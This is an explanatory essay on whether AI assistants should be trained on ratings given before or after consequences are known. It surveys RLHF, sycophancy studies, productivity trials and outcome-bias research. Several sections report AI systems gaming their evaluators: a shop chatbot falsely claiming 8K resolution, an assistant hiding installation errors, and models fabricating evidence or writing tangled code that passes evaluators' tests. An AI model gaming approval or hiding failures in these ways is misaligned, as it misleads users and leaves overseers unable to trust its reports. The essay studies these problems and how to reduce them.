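# Training AI assistants on feedback given after the consequences are known

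## Why feedback given before the outcome can mislead training

AI assistants learn partly from people's judgments of their answers. A person rates an answer or picks the better of two, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more common. People nearly always give this judgment right after reading. That may be fine for factual questions, but it is often too early to judge advice, because the value of advice depends on what happens to the person who follows it.

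The *evaluator* is the person or model whose judgment the training uses. *Immediate feedback* is a rating the evaluator gives at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows the consequences. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating the evaluator gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. Both stand in for *realized benefit*, which is how much the user actually gained or lost by acting on the answer. An evaluator giving immediate feedback can report only *foresight value*, the benefit they expect at that moment.

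### How ratings become behavior

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimizing the assistant against that model.

In the first step the developer samples answers from the assistant and asks evaluators to compare them, usually in pairs.

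The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It stands in for the evaluators, who are too slow and too expensive to consult on every answer that training generates. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that an evaluator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ on prompt $x$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big),$$

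where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting means adjusting $r$ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

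Here $\pi$ is the assistant's probability distribution over answers, KL measures how far it has moved from the starting distribution, and a larger $\beta$ pushes the assistant harder toward high scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this step. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the assistant toward the better-scoring ones in steps of limited size. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses recorded pairs of answers to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither algorithm receives information about what happened to the user after the conversation unless the ratings already contain it.

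*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. No program can verify advice to a shopper or a student, so the reward for that advice still comes from a person's preference or from a model trained to imitate it.

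### A shop assistant and a false claim

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which models in stock have it. The chatbot has the specifications, which show that none do. It could say so, or it could recommend one of the sets and confidently claim that it displays 8K. The customer can't check the claim, so the false answer seems more helpful and gets a better rating. The customer finds out when the television arrives, but by then the rating is already in the training data.

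In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on immediate feedback in a simulated shop of this kind, and one of the chatbots made this same false claim about 8K. This requires no intention to deceive, only that the starting model sometimes makes false claims and that those claims tend to win comparisons.

### Not seeing, not judging, not foreseeing

Ratings go wrong for several reasons, and a later rating does not cure all of them.

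An evaluator may be unable to see what the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. A clean log might then mean that the assistant did nothing, or that an installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If the user assumes that a clean log means nothing went wrong, the assistant gets a better rating for hiding an error than for showing it. Lang and colleagues define *overestimation error* as the amount by which a sequence of events looks better to the evaluator than it is. They prove that under certain conditions, RLHF on such partial views must produce an assistant that inflates its apparent performance, gives up real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

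An evaluator may also have all the necessary information and still be unable to judge an output. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Delaying their feedback would have helped only if something had exposed the errors in the meantime.

Training on later feedback is concerned with failures of foresight, in which the evaluator has read and understood the answer, but its value depends on events that have not happened yet. Liang and colleagues argue that an answer's helpfulness lies in its consequences, which come about through the user's own decisions, and that an evaluator at the end of a conversation can only predict those consequences.

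These categories overlap. The television case belongs partly with the hidden error messages, since a developer could have prevented the bad rating by giving the evaluator the specification sheet. But the evaluator couldn't learn from any specification sheet whether the customer will still be glad of the purchase in a year.

### Goodhart's law and sycophancy

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people or a training process optimize for the measure. Immediate approval may be a decent measure of benefit when nobody optimizes for it, because people who like a piece of advice are often right to like it. But training on approval reinforces whatever raises it. A shop's chatbot cannot improve the televisions in stock, so the easiest way for it to win approval may be to raise customers' expectations by describing the televisions more favorably.

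In such *over-optimization*, according to Lambert, the reward model's score usually keeps climbing while quality by an independent measure rises for a time and then falls. Sometimes quality never rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while the true reward stayed near zero. That proxy scored surface features of the text and used no human ratings, so the result illustrates the law but doesn't measure how strongly it applies to human approval.

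The best-documented form of the problem in assistants is *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Lambert gives a case from April 2025, when an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Agreement pleases the user immediately, while the harm it does tends to appear later. Sycophancy flatters a belief the user already holds, whereas the shop assistant's claim about 8K plants a new one. Both count as *misleading behavior*, meaning output that leaves users with false beliefs through false claims, exaggeration or omission.

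### Errors that average out and errors that training amplifies

Every forecast is sometimes wrong, and it may seem that immediate feedback must therefore be hopeless. It isn't, because much of the error does little harm. Shapira and colleagues supply the mathematics for telling harmless error from harmful. Let $g$ measure some trait of an answer, such as how far it exaggerates. When the push toward high scores is weak, the change in that trait after training is approximately

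$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[g] \;\approx\; \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

with the covariance taken over the answers the starting model would give. A trait grows if it goes together with reward. Now write the reward as $r = u + e$, where $u$ is realized benefit and $e$ is the evaluator's forecasting error. The covariance splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \mathrm{Cov}(g, u) + \mathrm{Cov}(g, e).$$

Suppose evaluators sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how crowded a restaurant will be, regardless of what the assistant wrote about it. Then $e$ is independent of $g$ and the last term is zero. The errors make the data noisier, so the developer needs more comparisons, but training still pushes in the direction of benefit.

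If exaggerating makes the evaluator too hopeful, training increases exaggeration whenever it inflates the evaluator's forecast by more than it harms the user. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the reward model only learns the evaluator's bias more accurately.

Errors in a reward do not always average out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) covers results for proxies whose errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are common compared with extreme merit. Selecting hard for the highest scores then mostly selects errors, and the optimization becomes useless or, in the worst regime, harmful. Errors that are independent of the assistant's wording do not pull training in a systematic direction, but a very noisy reward can still be unsafe to optimize without limit.

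Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and correction did on the rest. They then sampled several replies per prompt and kept the one with the top score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. The same optimization can therefore make an assistant more or less truthful, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

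### An experiment with human evaluators, and its flaws

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the study people most readily cite for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead. The researchers trained two language models of 7 billion parameters with PPO and asked people to judge the output before and after training. One task used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

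Approval went up in every setting, but correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right (the false positive rate) rose steeply.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
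| APPS, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The headline increases of 24.1% for QuALITY and 18.3% for APPS are the percentage-point differences between the first and last rows. On the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF, so reduced effort does not explain the increases. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and the models, when wrong, misled evaluators far less often.

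Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training run cut the QuALITY passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the passages. Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly and is rewarded only for arguments that sound right. About 35% of the programming prompts were also cut short.

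Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY run that used the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result, and nobody has isolated the other causes. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two settings. Wen and colleagues told them that they had deliberately limited the information to reflect how real evaluators work, though the original paper does not mention this.

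The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how much a competently built RLHF system misleads people. They come closer to showing what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, as in the shop example. The evaluators in the experiment also had too little time to judge, but they did not have to predict the future. Chandna and colleagues still regard the general danger as clear in theory and already seen in deployed systems, where it came from training on users' own feedback rather than paid annotators' ratings.

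### What could replace the early rating

The simplest remedy is to wait until the outcome has had time to appear, then ask the user for a *follow-up rating* or record the outcome directly. The developer must be able to reach users who will respond, link each outcome to the particular answer the assistant gave, and train on a schedule that allows for the delay. Real people also have to live with any bad advice in the meantime.

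Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences. In *hindsight simulation*, a model called the *simulator* generates what the user would probably do and what would result, and the evaluator sees this before rating. The simulator must be reasonably accurate and, more importantly, its mistakes must not depend on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt when it generates the state of the world, so that the assistant's praise for a television, for example, can't improve the simulated television's picture. The assistant should then be unable to exploit the simulator's remaining errors.

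A developer can also predict the outcome from a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Lambert mentions candidates such as a user regenerating an answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. The developer needs past cases with records of both the surrogate and the eventual outcome, and the link between them has to hold once the assistant is trained to improve the surrogate. It might not hold, because an assistant could get fewer angry messages either by giving better advice or by giving advice whose faults take longer to show.

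## Measuring the gap between approval and later benefit

Waiting for outcomes, simulating them and predicting them all cost more than asking for an immediate rating. Immediate ratings may be good enough for some uses, so a developer should check before paying for an alternative. The developer can do this with a randomized experiment that records each user's immediate rating and later outcome.

### Setting up the comparison

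The developer starts by choosing an outcome and a date to measure it. For a shop's chatbot, the outcome might be whether the customer still owns the television after 30 days and would buy it again. For a tutor, it might be the student's score on a test taken a month later without the tutor. The measure should account for the user's time and money, because advice that slightly improves a report but takes an extra hour may not be a benefit. The developer should also write down the outcome and date before collecting data (preregistration). Otherwise, the developer could easily try several outcomes and report whichever one gives the expected result.

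The user has to give the rating before the outcome is known. A customer who first rates the chatbot after installing the television is partly rating the television, which leaves the developer with hindsight feedback and no earlier rating to compare it to. The rating should use the same question as training, since users can answer "was this helpful?" and "was this accurate?" differently about the same conversation.

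The developer then randomly assigns users to versions of the assistant. If users chose their own version, those with easy problems might gather in one and make it look better than it is. Some experiments give an assistant to only a random part of the sample, which shows whether the assistant helps. To find out whether ratings pick the better version, the developer has to randomize versions. That question is more relevant to training, because training changes how an assistant answers.

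When the results come in, the developer compares everyone assigned to each version, including people who ignored the advice, because people who follow advice may be more motivated and might have done well anyway. Some users will never answer the later survey, a problem discussed in its own section below. Liang and colleagues collected both ratings and outcomes from human participants in their simulated shop, in a study described in a later section.

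### A worked example

Suppose users rate version A of an assistant 4.5 out of 5 on average and version B 4.1, but 50% of A's users benefit, compared with 65% of B's. A developer who releases A because of its higher ratings would help 15 fewer users per 100 than one who releases B. Training the assistant to prefer the answers that users rate higher would also push it toward A.

The sample has to be large enough to rank the versions reliably. With 100 users per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 1.5 to 28.5 points. With 400 users per version, it narrows to between 8 and 22 points.

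It is tempting to skip the comparison of versions and ask whether users who gave high ratings were the ones who benefited. That can give the opposite answer. Here is one way that 100 users of each version could produce the averages above:

| Version | Users giving 5 stars | Of these, how many benefit | Users giving fewer stars | Of these, how many benefit | Average rating | Share of all users who benefit |
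|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 44 | 20 | 6 | 4.5 | 50% |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50 | 25 | 4.1 | 65% |

Across both versions, 65% of the people who gave five stars benefited, compared with 44% of the rest. A user's rating therefore predicts whether that user benefits, even though the version with the higher ratings helps fewer people. The correlation may arise because people with easy problems tend to like the answer and also do well.

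With several versions, the developer can compare them in pairs. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that ratings and outcomes put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation is then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four versions make six pairs, and if the rankings agree on five of them, $\tau$ is about 0.67. Two versions make only one pair, on which useless ratings would still be right half the time. Pairs whose difference is within the noise should not count either way.

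If approval ratings agree with later benefit in the test, that supports relying on the ratings only for versions of the assistant similar to those tested. Under Goodhart's law, the agreement may not hold after heavy training for high ratings, so the test should include at least one version that the developer has already optimized heavily for approval.

Published studies have found three kinds of gap between approval and later benefit, and they don't all call for the same remedy. Sometimes people prefer the version that serves them worse, so training on their ratings makes the assistant less helpful. Sometimes people like or follow the advice but end up no better off, so their approval is weak evidence of benefit. And sometimes the assistant helps at first but the loss comes later. In that case, early ratings may accurately reflect the benefit at the time, and the developer needs to collect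 feedback later.

### Better work, lower ratings

The closest match to the worked example is an experiment on writing. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a writing assistant, with a final sample of 297 US workers. One version was an ordinary chat window beside a document. The other added a planning step, in which workers specified the reader, message and aim, then chose how to break the task into parts. Each worker wrote one business brief with their assigned version and a second with the ordinary version.

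The planning group wrote better first briefs but rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. A language model scored the briefs on seven qualities from 1 to 4, and the planning group averaged 0.09 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16), or about 0.29 standard deviations. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and found a larger advantage of 0.44 points, but they saw the original formatting, which the researchers had removed before the model scored the briefs. The planning group also did slightly better on the second brief, when nobody had the planning step.

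Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked people what their briefs had been about. Only 159 people replied. Among them, 65% of the planning group and 46% of the others could name the topic of the first brief, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be small or very large. Naming a topic is also a weak test of how well people remember their work. The researchers did not preregister the study.

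The lower ratings may not have been a mistake. The planning step raised the time spent on the first brief from 16 minutes to 28, and workers reported a heavier mental load. Someone who spends 12 extra minutes on a slightly better brief can reasonably call the tool less helpful, and the ordinary version might score higher on quality per hour. The second brief is better evidence for the planning version, because both groups spent about 11 minutes on it and the planning group still scored higher. Waiting to collect the ratings would not have corrected them, because a brief's quality is settled when the worker submits it and the workers could not compare their briefs with the other group's.

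Software developers have misjudged finished work in a similar way. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

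This result matters for hindsight feedback because the developers gave that last estimate after the outcome. They knew how long the work had taken but could not observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. An evaluator who sees consequences can have the same problem unless they also see what would have happened with a different answer.

The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026), which ran the trial, later repeated it with newer tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI may be missing from the experiment. It calls its data very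 weak evidence for the size of the improvement since early 2025 (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The finding about perception doesn't depend on AI still slowing people down, but the later estimates are too uncertain to show how large the gap between perceived and measured speed is now.

### Agreeable assistants

Unlike writing and programming, personal advice usually doesn't produce anything that someone else can score. It is also where the incentive to agree with the user is strongest.

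Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared three versions of GPT-4o in a three-week trial. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. A fourth group had no AI conversations. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

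After each session, users of the affirming version rated it as more helpful, felt better and more understood, and had stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the other two versions. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than users of the neutral version, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family as a source of advice.

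This reversal is small. The difference in satisfaction with social contacts was 0.19 points, and the measure was exploratory. People with the affirming version spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no significant difference between the affirming and neutral versions in feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility or rating oneself above others, which were among the trial's main outcomes. The comparison doesn't establish whether the advice turned out well or badly, so the trial is better evidence about how affirming conversations affect people's view of their relationships than about the quality of their decisions.

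The same researchers found that people's preference for the affirming version depended on what they were asked. In a separate study of 391 people, the affirming version scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but no higher for information and practical advice. In another, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer who asks "which would you rather continue with?" will therefore collect a stronger preference for agreement than one who asks which gave the better advice.

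Ratings from deployed assistants show a similar pattern at a much larger scale, though without random assignment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false or to let the assistant make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

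The 1.5 million conversations had no ratings, so Sharma and colleagues measured approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

When the transcript showed that harm had already happened, the thumbs-up share depended on the type of harm. It was well below average where users had made judgments or taken actions that went against their own values. These users often expressed regret, for example over sending their partner a message the assistant had written. The share stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. In the larger sample, these users had canceled subscriptions and ended relationships because of their false beliefs, and most still expressed those beliefs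 and showed no regret.

The low ratings after regret fit the idea that people correct their approval once they see the consequences, but the ratings are partly a result of the method. The classifier used regret as a sign of harm, and people who voice regret tend to give a thumbs-down. The false beliefs are more informative, because someone who still believes in a conspiracy will still approve of the assistant that confirmed it, however late the developer asks.

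These ratings came only from people who chose to give them, they covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies per prompt and selected more and more strongly for those the model scored highest. The rate of disempowering replies changed little. The preference model did not strongly favor such replies, despite the leaning in users' raw ratings, but it did not reduce them much either.

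OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that user ratings can diverge from good judgment in a released product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Before release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, and they seemed to like it. Standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

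Besides flattering people, the new version of GPT‑4o validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its early assessment, the company said the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

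OpenAI's test compared early approval of two versions, but its account describes no measure of what later happened to the people who used them. The company also had no deployment test for sycophancy, which might have caught the problem without waiting for later outcomes. The episode shows that a developer can release a worse version because users like it, but not how much worse off those users were. Several things changed at once, so it also doesn't establish that the thumbs data was the cause.

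### Advice that people follow without lasting gain

People can value advice enough to act on it and still be no better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial that studied this with 2,302 UK residents. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied whether the model was told to be especially careful, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had personal information about the user. A control group talked with the same model about hobbies.

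Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Yet immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly worse well-being than the control group, based on a combination of standard questionnaires. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared.

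The trial also shows why the comparison has to include everyone. People who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not, and their well-being had improved more. The same was true of people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies, so a developer could not conclude from the followers alone that the advice worked. Acting on any suggestion may help, or people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better.

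Everyone talked to an AI, so the trial didn't test whether either conversation was better than none. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. General well-being may also be too broad a measure, since someone can improve a CV or see a doctor without feeling measurably happier two weeks later. A filter blocked potentially harmful answers, so the absence of harm can't be generalized to assistants without one. The trial shows that following advice is a poor proxy for benefiting from it, but it is less direct evidence about ratings, because following advice is not the same as rating it highly.

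Giving the model personal information helped a little. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up was slightly higher than with advice that was not personalized. The personalized version therefore ranked higher on both uptake and outcome, but it still did no better than a chat about hobbies.

### Help now, loss later

A student can get more answers right while using an assistant but fewer right once it is taken away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could just ask for the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three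 more problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Correct without AI, after using it | Correct in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that threshold by copying its answers. Weaker participants therefore stayed in the AI group but were excluded from the control group, which lost 43 of 163 people while the AI group lost 6 of 191. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had the assistant. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which was still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped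 more problems in all three experiments, which the researchers read as giving up sooner, but in the second experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference might be due to the kind of person who asks for hints. If it is due to the kind of help they received, a developer could reduce the later loss by training the assistant to give hints to people who are trying to learn.

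"Later" in these experiments means a few minutes later. Nobody tested the participants again the next day, and the loss might fade or grow with regular use. The main results also include no ratings of the assistant, so they can't show that people approved of what harmed them. The AI group does better while the assistant is available and worse just afterward. Which of these measurements counts as benefit depends on the user's purpose. Someone who needs the answer to one fraction problem has lost little, but a student with an exam next week has been badly served, even if both would give the assistant five stars.

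### Where early judgments carried information

Early judgments are still useful. OpenAI, writing about its own failed update, says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, because a user can see broken code or a misunderstood question right away. A thumbs-up on advice is harder to interpret, since users give it both to good advice and to advice whose faults have not shown yet. A developer might therefore trust early complaints more than early praise.

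Forecasts can also distinguish better uses of AI from worse ones even when they are wrong about the size of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data from the later programming trial. AI sped up work by about 6% overall, but by about 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before random assignment, it would speed up substantially. Such judgments can still be useful for training on comparisons, which depends mostly on how the options are ranked.

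In the advice trial, people's stated intentions right after the conversation strongly predicted whether they later reported following the advice. Following advice doesn't necessarily mean benefiting from it, but a developer could use these stated intentions to decide which conversations to follow up, since advice that nobody acts on has few consequences to measure.

None of these cases is a full success for immediate ratings, meaning a randomized comparison in which the version people rated higher also served them better later. Such cases may still be common, since researchers tend to look where they expect a gap. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because uncritical agreement could do harm there. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how often ratings mislead across ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or finding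 a train, where the user learns within minutes whether the answer worked.

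## Deciding whether to judge the decision or the outcome

A developer who finds that approval and benefit diverge still has to decide whether the later feedback should score the decision or the outcome. Suppose an assistant advises a traveler to leave for the airport three hours before a flight, but an accident closes the road and the traveler misses the flight. Another traveler follows advice to leave 50 minutes before a flight and catches it only because it is late. The second piece of advice led to the better outcome, even though the first was better given what anyone could have known beforehand.

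The argument for judging the decision is that an assistant can repeat good reasoning but not good luck. If training penalizes the three-hour advice, the assistant will give worse advice to the next traveler, who will probably find the road open. But this standard works only if the evaluator knows what the assistant knew and can tell whether it used that knowledge well.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, hold that information arriving after a decision has no direct bearing on its quality, though they accept outcomes as indirect evidence. Evaluators often can't see what the decision maker knew, but they can infer some of it from the result. The results of a series of similar decisions also reveal how likely each outcome was. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. In the example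 of the shop's chatbot, the customer gets the first evidence that the 8K claim was false from the television itself.

Evaluators can also be poor judges of a decision when nothing is hidden. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a language-model judge ranked versions of a system that recommends a series of interventions, and put the version with the worst outcomes first. That version recommended too much, in long and confident prose, which such judges tend to favor. The test covered one kind of task, and the outcomes came from the researchers' own scoring rule rather than real life.

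### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

It might seem that an evaluator could learn the outcome and still judge the decision fairly. Two well-known biases make this difficult.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Some students weren't told which ending had happened. The others were told that a particular one had, which for most of them was false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description. Students who were told that the British had won gave that ending an average probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who weren't told an ending. Across 24 such comparisons,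 telling students that an ending had happened always raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, which was not significantly better. An evaluator with this bias will blame an assistant for failing to foresee an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

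FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat this second experiment. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failed attempt has a similar title and almost the same wording, so it may use the same data. The size of the bias in any particular group of evaluators is therefore uncertain.

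*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could be known when it was made. It can occur even when the evaluator knows the exact probabilities, which rules out hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey tested it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision higher when the man survived. The researchers afterward asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, but those seven showed the bias too.

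Later researchers reused the heart operation case with much larger samples. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their replication and showed each person only one ending, so nobody could compare the two endings. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset of more than 2,000 people, includes the same case.

| Source | People rating the physician's decision | Mean rating, patient survived | Mean rating, patient died |
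|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| *Twin-2K-500* | over 2,000 | 1.66 | 0.88 |

The survey seems to have given a death rate of 8% in the version where the man survives and 2% in the version where he dies. If so, people rated the safer decision lower.

Outcome bias thus has firmer support than hindsight bias, at least in this one case. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who said it should not still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A developer who wants evaluators to judge the decision therefore has to tell them so, but can't assume they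 will then ignore the outcome.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, outcome bias led people to trust the worse decision maker. They asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose card decks for both of them, with a red card winning $20. In one version, the fellow student draws first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red card. When the fellow student had drawn a red card, switched and won again, 13 people became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. When the fellow student had drawn a black card, switched and lost again, 3 became more willing and 12 less. An assistant that takes a bad risk and succeeds could earn the same undeserved trust.

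### Accountability for the process or the result

Organizations face this choice with their staff. They can hold people accountable for their results (*outcome accountability*) or require them to justify how they reached a decision, regardless of the result (*process accountability*). The closest counterpart to process accountability in AI training is process supervision, which rewards the steps toward an answer and is also a safeguard against manipulation.

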